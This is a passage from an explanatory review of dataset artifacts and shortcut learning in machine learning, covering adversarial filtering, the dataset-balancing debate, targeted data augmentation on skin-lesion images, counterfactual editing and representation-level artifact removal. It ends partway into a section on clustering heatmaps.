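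Sentences written by language models also contain clues to the label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers that never saw the premise did well on inference data written by three models. A classifier trained on one model's sentences did much better on another model's than on SNLI, so the models' sentences may share patterns.

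Gururangan and colleagues warned against training only on hard examples. If a developer deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mostly in entailments and neutral pairs, so it becomes a clue to those labels, just as the frame became a sign of a benign mole. The easy examples also teach useful facts, such as that a dog is an animal. The problem lies in the proportions of the examples, not in errors in any one of them, so the researchers preferred balancing the clues across labels to eliminating them.

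### Adversarial filtering

Balancing requires a list of the clues. AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, was designed to work without one. The method first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), a dataset of commonsense questions, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it more widely. It works as follows:

1. Train a large model on a small part of the data, 10% in the case of SNLI, and set that part aside. Use the model to turn every remaining example into a list of numbers.
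2. Split the remaining examples at random. Train a simple linear classifier on one portion and have it predict the labels of the rest. Repeat with many different splits.
3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were correct. An example that the classifiers got right in 57 of 60 attempts scores 0.95.
4. Delete the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, provided they exceed a threshold.
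5. Repeat from step 2 until the dataset reaches a minimum size or too few examples exceed the threshold.

The classifiers never train on the example they are predicting. If they still get its answer right almost every time, the other examples must contain a regularity that predicts it. Repeating the process matters because deleting examples changes which regularities are left.

Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to cut SNLI from 550,000 examples to 182,000, then compared models trained on the full and filtered datasets. They tested them on HANS, whose sentence pairs are built to catch models that rely on shared words. Filtering raised accuracy on the three kinds of HANS pair from 88% to 94%, from 28% to 46% and from 22% to 39%. Training on a random third of SNLI gave only 57%, 20% and 14%, so the gain came from the choice of examples. On other tests the differences were small, and sometimes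 the full dataset or the random third did better.

The results for images were less favourable, because filtering with AFLite beat random deletion but did worse than keeping all the data. On a test set of unusual photographs, the strongest network scored 20.6% after training on all of ImageNet, 10.4% after training on the 40% that AFLite kept, and 8.5% after training on a random 40%.

A stricter filter reduced SNLI to 92,000 training examples, and Le Bras and colleagues also evaluated models on filtered test data. The accuracy of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. They take this as a sign that the original benchmark overstated what models could do. But they had used RoBERTa's representation to identify which examples were too easy, so the filtering method itself partly explains the low score. When they used an older model's representation instead, RoBERTa scored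 78.9%. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove examples that are easy for legitimate reasons.

### How far balancing should go

AFLite removes whatever is predictable, without distinguishing a clue from a fact. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, defend a principled version of this. They argue that in a language-understanding task, no single feature should carry information about the label. If there are two labels, then for every word

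P(label | word) = 0.5.

Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually signals a positive review, but a competent reader knows that it can be negated or sarcastic and doesn't judge by the word alone. On this view, its correlation with positive reviews reflects how often people use it in them, and a model that relies on it hasn't shown that it can combine words into a meaning.

They also show why collecting more data doesn't help. Suppose that people draw examples from a perfectly balanced source, but whenever "amazing" occurs in a negative review, they reject the example with probability r and draw again. Among the collected examples that contain the word, the share of positive reviews is

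1 / (2 − r).

If r is 0.5, the share is two thirds, however many examples people collect. More data only make a bias easier to detect. The usual test statistic for a share p among n examples is

z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25/n).

If 52% of a word's occurrences are in positive reviews, z is 0.8 after 400 occurrences, which could easily be chance. After 40,000 occurrences, z is 8, too large to plausibly be chance.

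Gardner and colleagues applied a three-label version of this test to SNLI and found a very large number of suspect words, including common ones such as "for" and "to". To check whether models use these words, they gave a trained model single words as input. The most suspect words raised the probability of the associated label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the least suspect ones. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so this is only indirect evidence about whole sentences.

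Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that balancing single words is both too little and, if taken further, too much. Consider four training examples:

- "very good": positive
- "very bad": negative
- "not good": negative
- "not bad": positive

Every word occurs once with each label, so the set passes Gardner and colleagues' test. But a model can still memorise the pairs, and it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". To prevent this, a developer would have to balance pairs of words too, so that "not good" occurred equally often with both labels. A model could then no longer learn from the data that "not" reverses the meaning of "good". If every combination is balanced, up to the length of the longest text, the texts contain no information about the label.

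This argument refutes the idea of balancing everything, but Gardner and colleagues asked only for single features to be balanced and expected the meaning to lie in combinations of features. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing removes all the spurious correlations and still leaves enough to learn from.

Schwartz and Stanovsky's second argument is that people need defaults. Someone who hears that a friend received a gift assumes the friend is happy, unless there is reason to think otherwise. Balancing would remove such assumptions along with the artifacts. They would rather give models more examples of negation, sarcasm and other contexts that override the default, and let the models decline to answer when the context is insufficient. However, they do not want models to use social stereotypes as defaults.

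Much of the disagreement is about what the model is for. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system meant only to sort film reviews accurately should use the word "amazing", but they object to relying on that word in a test of whether a machine understands language. The dispute hardly arises for frames around moles, because no dermatologist needs a default diagnosis based on a frame.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also point out that filtered datasets don't stay difficult. When researchers released HellaSwag, a set of commonsense questions filtered against the models of 2019, the best early score was 47%. Larger models reached 93% within about two years. Filtering removes the patterns that one model can exploit, but a stronger model may find subtler ones, or it may just be better at the task.

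### Selecting examples without group labels

Several newer methods use a model's behaviour during training to guess which examples contradict the shortcut. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) presents one called Targeted Augmentations for Bias Mitigation (TAB). TAB first trains an ordinary network and records its loss on every example after each pass through the data. The loss usually falls early for examples that fit the shortcut and later for the others. TAB then splits each class into two clusters according to these loss histories, repeats randomly chosen examples from the smaller cluster until both are the same size, and trains a new network on the rebalanced data.

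TAB creates no new images, despite the word "augmentations" in its name. Sony AI, where the work originated, describes the method as oversampling. TAB is easy to confuse with *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023), an earlier paper on the separate method of pasting frames onto images of both classes.

TAB raised worst-group accuracy from 44.9% to 55.9% on Waterbirds and from 34.8% to 40.0% on a reduced version of CelebA. A method with access to group labels reached 68.5% and 85.7%. The starting figures are much lower than Idrissi and colleagues' partly because nobody used group labels to choose the models. On both datasets, the smaller clusters contained only about 41% of the examples that contradicted the shortcut, which may explain the limited gains. TAB also requires training the model twice, the second time on up to twice as much data.

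Other researchers want small training sets to save computing time. A coreset is a subset of the data chosen so that a model trained on it does nearly as well as one trained on everything. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines how coreset selection affects bias, using ten datasets, five ways of scoring examples and several rules for choosing examples by their scores. One score, EL2N, measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the correct answer, so a high score means a difficult example. The table gives worst-group accuracy for coresets containing 40% of the data.

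| Dataset | Random | Most difficult | Easiest | Random, groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 74.6 | 30.2 | 83.3 |
| MetaShift | 73.8 | 78.5 | 58.6 | 78.5 |
| CivilComments | 77.4 | 63.0 | 43.2 | 72.0 |
| CelebA | 58.9 | 38.3 | 79.0 | 71.1 |

Choosing difficult examples worked better than choosing at random on six of the ten datasets and worse on three. On CelebA, the easiest examples gave the best result. A developer who doesn't know the bias can't tell in advance whether choosing difficult examples will help.

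The experimenters also chose very small subsets with the same number of examples from each group, taking either the most difficult examples in each group or random ones. The association between label and artifact was equally strong in both versions, but the difficult examples did no better than the random ones on the worst-performing group, and sometimes did worse. Some of the most difficult examples are mislabelled or so unusual that a model learns little from them, so balancing the groups is not enough if the examples are poor.

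A single difficulty score also mixes the difficulty of the bird with that of its background, so a common bird may seem difficult only because its background is unusual for its class. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* separates the two by training two networks. The first is trained with extra weight on examples it already gets right, which pushes it towards the background. The second is trained with the first one's predictions added to its own, so it gains little by learning the background again and has to learn the bird. The first network's average loss over training then gives a difficulty score for the background, and the second's gives one for the bird.

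The method starts with images whose backgrounds were difficult for the first network, since these tend to contradict the shortcut. If the subset is small, it fills the remaining places with images from all levels of bird difficulty to preserve variety. Otherwise, it favors images with easy birds. The table compares ordinary training on all the data with training on the selected 10%.

| Dataset | All data, worst group | Selected 10%, worst group | Random 10%, worst group |
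|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2 | 91.9 | 62.2 |
| Coloured digits | 56.6 | 83.4 | 1.8 |
| MetaShift | 73.2 | 79.4 | 66.0 |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0 | 84.3 | 51.1 |

These gains are large for a method that uses no group labels, but average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. A random subset balanced using group labels did slightly better on the worst group, at 92.7%. Developers save computing time only if they reuse the subset, because they must first train both networks on all the data.

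Developers can keep training examples that contradict a shortcut or delete those that teach it. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, trace a model's reliance on a shortcut to a small number of training examples in which the spurious feature is simple and the core feature is hard to learn. Removing them reduces that reliance without anyone having to identify the shortcut first. *Better than Balancing* estimates each example's influence on the trained model and deletes those that contribute most to the reliance. Pruning only for efficiency does not guard against bias, and Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025), in *DROP*, found that existing pruning methods can produce highly biased classifiers.

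### Filtering text for language models

Developers of language models delete unwanted text on a much larger scale. C4, a widely used collection of web pages, excludes every page that contains a word from a blocklist of offensive terms. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) estimated that this blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6% of those in White-aligned English. It also removed many harmless pages that mention gay or lesbian people. The filter itself relies on a spurious correlation between listed words and offensive content.

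Replacing the blocklist with a trained classifier doesn't necessarily solve this. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) studied several ways of making language models less toxic, including further training on text that a classifier had rated harmless. The models became worse at predicting African American English and text that mentions minority groups. Xu and colleagues blame the labelled data used to train such classifiers, in which dialect and mentions of minorities correlate with toxicity.

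Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* for keeping some toxic text in the training data. They trained small language models on clean web pages mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for toxic posts. Including some toxic text made the models' internal representation of toxicity more clearly separated from other features. Adjusting that representation during text generation then reduced toxicity with less damage to general abilities than in a model trained only on clean pages. Without the adjustment, the added text made the models' output more toxic.

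## Inserting the artifact across all classes

A developer can also weaken the link between frames and malignancy by pasting frames onto the training photographs. Targeted data augmentation (TDA) does this at random in every class, so both benign and malignant moles often appear with a frame. Data augmentation is the common practice of training on altered copies of the data, such as rotated or recoloured images, and in TDA the alteration imitates one suspected artifact.

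### The four steps and the test

Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues divide the method into four steps:

1. Identify the artifact. People look through the images, label what they find and calculate class ratios.
2. Design the insertion. For frames, the team prepared six black borders, which a program scaled and rotated at random. For rulers, the program copied real rulers from some photographs onto others.
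3. Train. The program inserts the artifact into each training image with probability p and leaves the label unchanged.
4. Evaluate. The developer tests the model on ordinary images and then measures how much the artifact still affects it.

*Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* suggests extending the approach beyond pictures by randomly changing the country of origin in a table, swapping "he" and "she" in text, and adding city noise to birdsong. The last example is about pigeons, which people often record in cities, so a model could learn to recognise traffic instead of the bird.

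The measurement in step 4 is counterfactual bias insertion (CBI), which members of the same team introduced in 2021. The tester records the model's prediction for every test image, inserts the artifact into all of the images, and records the predictions again. For image k,

switched(k) = 1 if the predicted class changed, and 0 if it did not.

The sum over all images is zero for a model that is completely invariant to the inserted artifact. CBI requires no labels, but it also takes no account of whether the predictions are right. A model that calls every mole benign gets a perfect score. The team therefore also reports the F1 score, which combines precision (for example, the share of "malignant" answers that are right) with recall (the share of malignant moles the model finds):

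F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

### The case for adding instead of removing

Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues present TDA as a way to avoid the traces that retouching leaves. Pasting in an artifact is also easier than inpainting, because the program only has to cover skin, not generate it.

The clinic also doesn't have to clean its photographs, because a model that ignores frames can process them unedited. TDA requires no change to the network or the loss function, and developers can combine it with other remedies. But the team acknowledges that someone still has to find the artifact first. *Data augmentation and explainability for bias discovery and mitigation in deep learning* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła, 2023) describes the goal as reducing the influence of bias rather than eliminating it.

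Insertion also shows the network the same mole with and without a frame. The team trained for five passes through the data. If the program decides again on each pass whether to add a frame, and p is 0.5, a photograph that originally had no frame has a 94% chance of appearing at least once each way. Its label stays the same, so a network that changes its answer because of the frame gets a higher loss.

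### How far insertion weakens the link

If a share r of the images in a class already has the artifact, insertion with probability p raises the share to

r + (1 − r)p.

The table applies this to the annotated skin sample. The last column shows how much adding a frame to a photograph should multiply the odds of malignancy, based on the training data.

| p | Malignant with frame | Benign with frame | Class ratio | Effect of adding a frame on the odds |
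|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.1% | 5.2% | 5.01 | × 6.4 |
| 0.25 | 44.5% | 28.9% | 1.54 | × 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 63.0% | 52.6% | 1.20 | × 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 81.5% | 76.3% | 1.07 | × 1.4 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | no unframed images left |

Even a fairly low p removes most of the association, but the class ratio reaches 1 only when every image has a frame.

The last column falls more slowly than the class ratio because a missing frame is evidence too. Before insertion, 94.8% of benign and 73.95% of malignant images have no frame. Insertion multiplies both shares by (1 − p), which cancels out:

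0.948(1 − p) / 0.7395(1 − p) ≈ 1.28.

The absence of a frame therefore favors a benign diagnosis by a factor of 1.28 for every p below 1. Adding a frame replaces this evidence with the evidence from the frame, so the total effect is the class ratio times 1.28.

This matters for borderline cases. Suppose a model follows the training statistics exactly and uses a 50% cut-off, and suppose frames are unrelated to a mole's appearance within each class. Without insertion, pasting on a frame changes the model's answer for any mole it had given a 13% to 50% chance of malignancy. With p = 0.5, that range shrinks to 39% to 50%. Setting p to 1 removes the remaining incentive to use the frame, but the network then never trains on an unframed mole, which is the reverse of the problem with cropping.

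Unequal insertion can equalise the rates exactly. If the developer pastes frames only onto benign images, with probability q, the two rates match when

0.0520 + 0.948q = 0.2605, so q ≈ 0.22.

A developer would add frames to about 417 of the 1,897 unframed benign photographs. Frames would then appear in 26% of the images in each class, so they would no longer help predict an image's class. Without the added frames, the developer would have to delete 440 malignant photographs to equalise the rates.

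These calculations assume that the network can't distinguish a pasted frame from a natural one. If it can, the natural frames remain as informative as before, with a class ratio of 5.01 among the images that received no pasted frame. Inserting frames only into benign images would then add another bias, because a pasted frame would be a sure sign of a benign mole. Inserting them into all classes with the same p is less exact but safer, because a recognisable pasted frame then doesn't help predict the class.

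Real artifacts from other training images, like the copied rulers, should be harder to recognise. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists a related technique that swaps shortcut features between examples during training. When developers can't imitate an artifact convincingly in pixels, they can add its trace to the network's internal representation.

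### Experiments with frames, rulers and glasses

Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues tested TDA on skin photographs and on 58,658 faces labelled male or female. In the face data, about 11% of the men but only 1.4% of the women wore glasses, a class ratio of 7.79. The program pasted glasses a third of the way down the face, without rotating or resizing them.

The team trained three kinds of network. DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B2 are convolutional networks, which apply small filters to one part of the image at a time. The Vision Transformer (ViT) splits the image into patches and can relate each patch to all the others. The team used six frames and thirty pairs of glasses for training, and five new frames and eight new pairs of glasses for testing.

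The table gives the number of predictions that changed when the testers inserted the artifact, out of about 7,530 skin photographs or 11,649 faces. These counts are averages over the inserted masks, so they are not whole numbers. The F1 scores are for unaltered test images, first with ordinary training and then with the value of p that gave the fewest changed predictions.

| Artifact | Network | No insertion in training | p = 0.5 | Fewest changes | F1 (%) |
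|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | DenseNet | 1,928.8 | 49.8 | 49.8 (p = 0.5) | 88.2 → 88.2 |
| Frame | EfficientNet | 504.2 | 310.0 | 187.0 (p = 0.25) | 86.6 → 83.2 |
| Frame | ViT | 5,014.2 | 161.2 | 87.2 (p = 1) | 88.9 → 90.3 |
| Ruler | DenseNet | 142.4 | 92.0 | 77.2 (p = 0.25) | 89.6 → 89.8 |
| Ruler | EfficientNet | 173.4 | 157.4 | 93.0 (p = 1) | 87.9 → 88.6 |
| Ruler | ViT | 189.4 | 37.0 | 33.6 (p = 1) | 88.9 → 78.8 |
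| Glasses | DenseNet | 908.4 | 284.8 | 235.6 (p = 0.25) | 96.9 → 97.0 |
| Glasses | EfficientNet | 800.9 | 273.6 | 237.4 (p = 0.75) | 96.4 → 96.7 |
| Glasses | ViT | 262.1 | 160.3 | 144.6 (p = 1) | 97.7 → 97.3 |

TDA worked well against frames for both DenseNet and ViT. Without it, pasting a frame onto the images changed two thirds of ViT's predictions, all from benign to malignant, and F1 on the framed images was 32%. After training with p = 1, it was 88%. The researchers suspect that ViT is especially sensitive to frames because it processes the whole image at once. Testing on unaltered images did not reveal this weakness, since ViT's F1 on them was as good as that of the other networks.

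With ordinary training, 99% of the changes in DenseNet's predictions under a frame were from benign to malignant. With p = 0.5, 40% of the remaining changes went that way and 60% went the other way, so the systematic bias towards "malignant" had disappeared. EfficientNet still had this bias at p = 0.25, with 92% of the remaining changes going from benign to malignant.

### How strong the evidence is

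The increase in the error rate is negligible for the glasses, as the paper's summary claims for the method overall, but not for ViT trained with rulers, whose F1 fell from about 89% to between 79% and 80% at every p. Some loss is normal when a network stops using a shortcut that works on the test set, but rulers predict the diagnosis too weakly to explain a drop of nine or ten points. EfficientNet's F1 also fell steadily, from 86.6% to 73.0% at p = 1, as the share of inserted frames rose.

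The researchers also state that insertion reduced the number of changed predictions in every case, but their table contains an exception. When ViT was trained with rulers at p = 0.75, 290 of its predictions changed, compared with 189.4 without insertion. The neighbouring values of p gave 37 and 33.6, so the outlier may be a bad training run. The paper reports no repeated runs, so it is hard to know how much any single figure would vary.

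There is probably a copying error as well. For frames at p = 0.25, the rows for ViT and EfficientNet are identical except for one number. In the ViT row, the percentages for the two directions of change don't add up to 100, so the shared numbers most likely belong to EfficientNet. If they don't, EfficientNet's best result for frames is 204.8 changed predictions instead of 187.0.

The improvements the team highlights for frames (38 times fewer changes for DenseNet, 2.7 for EfficientNet and 57 for ViT) use the most favourable p for each network, but a developer would have to choose p in advance. At p = 0.5, which the researchers recommend as the best general compromise, the factors are about 39, 1.6 and 31, which are still large for DenseNet and ViT.

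The factors also depend heavily on the starting point. In *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022) ran CBI on an EfficientNet-B2 trained for up to 20 passes, which reached an F1 of 92%. Adding a frame to the 7,530 skin photographs in the test set changed 129 predictions on average, compared with 504.2 for the same kind of network in the 2025 paper. Better ordinary training may make as much difference as TDA did for EfficientNet.

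The 2022 results also varied widely from one frame to another, with an average of 129 and a standard deviation of 119. Thin frames mostly changed predictions from malignant to benign, while large frames mostly changed them from benign to malignant. A developer who inserts only one type of frame could therefore miss errors in one direction.

Rulers are somewhat more common around malignant moles in the annotated sample, yet pasting rulers into images mostly changed the networks' predictions from malignant to benign. Perhaps the pasted ruler sometimes hid part of the lesion, in which case a changed prediction is not always a sign of a shortcut. Or perhaps the networks had learned something about rulers that the simple counts don't capture.

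The main limitation is that the training and the test used the same kind of pasted artifact. The individual frames differed, but a network could still have learned to ignore pasted frames while relying on natural ones. Measuring its accuracy on benign moles with natural frames, the group that the shortcut harms, would check this directly, but the paper's tables don't include this. The team also didn't test erasing the artifacts on the same images. Their results show that insertion can make networks much less sensitive to inserted artifacts, but not that it works better than erasing them.

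### Randomising the background

Unlike a frame, a background is present in every photograph, so a developer can replace backgrounds at random in every image without leaving a class of untouched images that the model could recognize by the missing artifact. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tried this with ImageNet photographs of nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and vehicles. A program cut out each object and pasted it onto the background of a randomly chosen image. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 11%.

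| Training images | Original test images | Pasted onto same-class background | Pasted onto random background | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 40.5 |
| Random backgrounds | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 14.6 |
| Original, about four times as many | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 43.6 |

The two middle columns contain the same cut-and-paste flaws, so the difference between them isolates the effect of the background. Ordinary training left a gap of 20 points, and training on random backgrounds closed it.

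Performance on the original images was almost 13 points lower. Part of this drop must come from losing useful context, since many objects are easier to recognise in their usual surroundings. But the network had also trained only on roughly cut-out objects, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Mixing altered and unaltered images, as TDA does when p is below 1, should reduce the second problem.

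In the bottom row, a network trained on four times as many ordinary photographs did better than the randomised one, even on random backgrounds. It still depended much more on the background, with a gap of 14 points, but it was so much better at recognising objects that this more than made up for the difference.

In *CAMEO*, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) applied the idea to the skin around moles. They started with 774 melanomas and 774 other lesions from HAM10000. A program used the parts of each image that most influenced an existing classifier to estimate where the lesion was, then repainted everything else with synthetic skin of various tones. They then trained a network on the original and repainted images of both classes.

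To test it, they placed 150 lesions on six skin tones. The share of predictions that changed fell from 19.8% with ordinary training to 5.4%. Over five training runs, average accuracy on repainted test images rose from 74.5% to 81.5%, while accuracy on the originals stayed about the same (82.7% and 83.6%).

The backgrounds did not need to look like real skin. Random backgrounds that didn't look like skin tones scored 81.6% on the repainted images, against 81.0% for realistic ones in the comparable run. Yet an early version of the method, which filled the background with one flat colour, scored only 56.4%. Attia and Mukherjee conclude that an unrealistic fill becomes a new shortcut. Another factor may be that only the final version seems, from their description, to have treated both classes alike. A flat colour that appears mostly behind melanomas would predict melanoma, just as a recognisable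 frame pasted onto one class would predict that class.

Becoming less sensitive to repainted skin also hardly improved the network's accuracy on real patients with darker skin. On 100 photographs of such patients from other clinics, accuracy rose only from 64% to 66%. A network trained without repainting on the full, unbalanced collection of 6,998 photographs scored 82% on the same 100. Attia and Mukherjee attribute much of the difficulty to other differences between the two collections.

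### Choosing what to randomise

Random backgrounds can destroy useful information. In wildlife photographs from fixed cameras, the exact arrangement of trees behind an animal is irrelevant to its species, but the type of habitat is not, because no wild elephant will walk past a camera in Guatemala. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, therefore recommend randomising only those features of a location that don't help at new locations. (Their "targeted augmentations" are a broader idea than TDA, despite the similar name.)

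For camera images, they pasted each animal only onto backgrounds from cameras that had also photographed its species. For bird recordings, they pasted each call onto recordings from the same region. The table compares this with pasting onto any background. The figures are F1 scores in percent, averaged over species, for cameras and microphones not in the training data.

| Training | Camera images | Bird recordings |
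|---|---|---|
| No insertion | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Any background | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Background from a suitable location | 36.5 | 37.8 |

Random insertion helped in both tasks, but selective insertion helped more. In a third task, finding tumours in tissue slides, each hospital's staining process gave its slides a characteristic colour. Randomly varying that colour raised accuracy on slides from new hospitals to 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best rival method. The gains were smaller for CLIP, a large model already trained on many images and captions, at 1 to 2 points.

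Gao and colleagues also prove a result for a simple linear model that explains the pattern. Let C be the extra error of a model that ignores every feature that varies between locations, including the useful ones. Suppose that there are D training locations and d such features, with D smaller than d. Then, with unlimited images from each location:

- without augmentation, the expected extra error is at least C(1 − D/d);
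- if the developer randomises all the location features, it is exactly C, however many locations there are;
- if the developer randomises only the useless ones, it shrinks roughly in proportion to (log D)/D, once there are enough locations to learn the useful ones.

In their simulations, 5 location features were useful and 500 were not. With 50 training locations, ordinary training leaves at least 90% of C, because 50 locations are far too few to show which features matter. More photographs from the same 50 cameras wouldn't help. Selective randomisation reduces the problem from 505 features to 5, but only if someone knows which 5 to keep. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (2025) uses the same division of features and extends the method to edits of an image's frequencies.

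### Editing the core feature instead

Whereas TDA changes the artifact and keeps the label, counterfactual editing changes the core feature, and with it the label, and leaves the rest of the text alone. For example, "The acting in this long film is superb" might become "The acting in this long film is dreadful". The word "long" then appears in one positive and one negative review, even if nobody suspected it was an artifact. If all the edits are like this, every unchanged word meets Gardner and colleagues' condition that no single word should predict the label.

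*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) tested the method on sentence pairs from SNLI. People revised either the premise or the hypothesis to change the relation between them. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses was right 69% of the time on the ordinary test set. After training on the original and revised pairs together, it was right only 44% of the time, so most of the clues in the hypotheses were gone.

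The next table shows how full models, which saw both sentences, performed with different training sets.

| Training pairs | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on revised pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 8,300 original and revised | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 64.3% |

The model trained on the small mixed set did slightly better on revised pairs than one trained on 60 times as many original pairs. It did worse on original pairs, even compared with a model trained on an equally small set without revisions. As with random backgrounds, it is hard to say how much of that loss comes from no longer using shortcuts that happen to work on the original test.

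Editors can also leave too much unchanged. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses what happens when several features legitimately indicate the label but the edits alter only a few of them. This is likely if editors favour certain changes, such as inserting "not". A legitimate clue that they never change then occurs with both labels, like "long" in the film review, so it looks irrelevant in the training data.

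### Generated images

An image generator can make changes that pasting can't, such as showing the same chest from a different angle. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) biased a collection of chest X-rays so that fluid around the lungs was more common in one sex than in the other. It then generated one synthetic image for each real one, with the proportions reversed. If 80% of the men in the real images had the condition, 20% of the men in the synthetic images would have it, which gives 50% across both sets. Adding the synthetic images improved the classifier at every level of bias, even though the generators were trained on the biased data.

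Generators can also make a bias worse. In 2022, Mikołajczyk and colleagues trained image generators on skin photographs and annotated a sample of the output. One generator produced frames in 365 of 1,000 malignant images and 84 of 1,000 benign ones, and the frames in the benign images were almost invisible. Some real benign photographs have large black frames, but none of the generated benign images did. The X-ray experimenters controlled both sex and disease, but these researchers controlled only the diagnosis, so the frames varied with it.

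Generated images had an inconsistent effect on classifiers. Before they were added, inserting a frame changed 129 predictions. Adding 15,000 malignant images from one type of generator reduced that number to 59, but images from another type raised it to 223. Developers who use generated images to balance the classes should therefore check them for artifacts first.

In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) adapted an existing generator to edit X-rays more precisely, changing one attribute, such as the direction of the beam, while preserving the rest of the patient's anatomy. They report that the edited images can reveal and reduce a classifier's reliance on a shortcut. A separate classifier detected the intended beam direction in 99.6% of cases. But when a similar classifier checked the edited images for fluid around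 the lungs, its result matched the original status in only 72.6% of them. Some of the mismatches may be classifier errors, and others may be edits that altered the disease.

### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

TDA requires someone to name the artifact. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses the model's own errors to find it. The method dates from *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), and Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, developed it further. It works as follows:

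1. Train an ordinary classifier, the "student".
2. For each training image, use an image generator to make a small, realistic edit that changes the student's answer.
3. Show the original and the edited image to a "teacher", who decides whether the core feature really changed.
4. If it didn't, add the edited image to the training data with its original label.
5. Retrain the student and repeat.

Suppose the student has learned to rely on frames, and the generator has to change the student's answer from "benign" to "malignant". The easiest edit may be to add a frame. A dermatologist sees the same harmless mole in both pictures, so the framed version enters the training data as benign. Starting from a framed malignant mole, the generator may remove the frame, adding an unframed malignant example. The method thus adds examples to the groups that contradict the shortcut, and nobody has to list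 artifacts or prepare masks.

The 2025 paper describes step 4 in two ways. In the main text, all the edited images enter the training data, each with the label the teacher assigns, but the formal algorithm adds only those in which the core feature stayed the same. Delzer and Bender's reason for leaving out the others is that when the generator changes the core feature, the resulting image usually belongs to a group that is already large, such as unframed benign moles, so adding it would increase the imbalance.

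Besides human teachers, Bender and colleagues use a second model trained on data without the spurious correlation, or a program that is given the parts of the image that matter and checks whether the edit changed them. These substitutes make large experiments possible because no one has to judge thousands of image pairs by hand. But a developer who already has an unbiased model, or a mask for every core feature, needs CFKD less. Experiments with these teachers show what the method can do with nearly perfect feedback.

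The teacher's answers also help with choosing a model when the validation data are biased. Feedback accuracy is the share of edits to validation images in which the core feature really changed:

feedback accuracy = genuine changes / all edited images.

The score will be low if the student relies on frames, because many edits will alter only the frame. The generator has to alter the lesion to change the answer of a student that relies on it. The developer can therefore use the score to compare models without labels for the artifact. Bender and colleagues report that CFKD outperformed the alternatives on five datasets.

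*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) automates the process without a teacher. The method finds the regions whose removal pushes the model towards a wrong answer, fills them with blurred or averaged pixels, and trains the model on the result with the original label. With CLIP, this raised accuracy by 5.7 points on ImageNet and by 18 points on a collection of drawings and other renditions. However, the method hides whatever the model relies on most, which could be a frame or the lesion itself, so it can teach the model to use more of the evidence in an image but not which evidence to ignore.

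## Adding or removing the artifact inside the network

A program can paste the same black frame onto any photograph, but artifacts such as shirt collars and mannequin heads look different in every picture. Developers can handle these by editing the network's internal representation instead of the image. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) presents a framework for this called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). One version adds the artifact's trace during training, and the other removes it when the model is in use. Both use the same formula with one setting changed.

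### Directions in the internal representation

A neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations, and passes them on. If a layer produces 500 activations, every image corresponds to a point in a 500-dimensional space.

Adding a feature to an image often moves its point in roughly the same direction, whatever else the image shows. A concept activation vector (CAV) is an estimate of that direction. To fit one for frames, a developer does the following:

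1. Collect some images with frames and some without.
2. Run them through the network and record the activations at one chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, to tell the two sets apart.
4. Scale the list of weights to length 1. This is the direction v.

The developer only has to sort images into two groups, without marking any pixels. The method therefore also works for artifacts that have no particular location, such as a change in brightness.

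### Finding the artifact by clustering heatmaps

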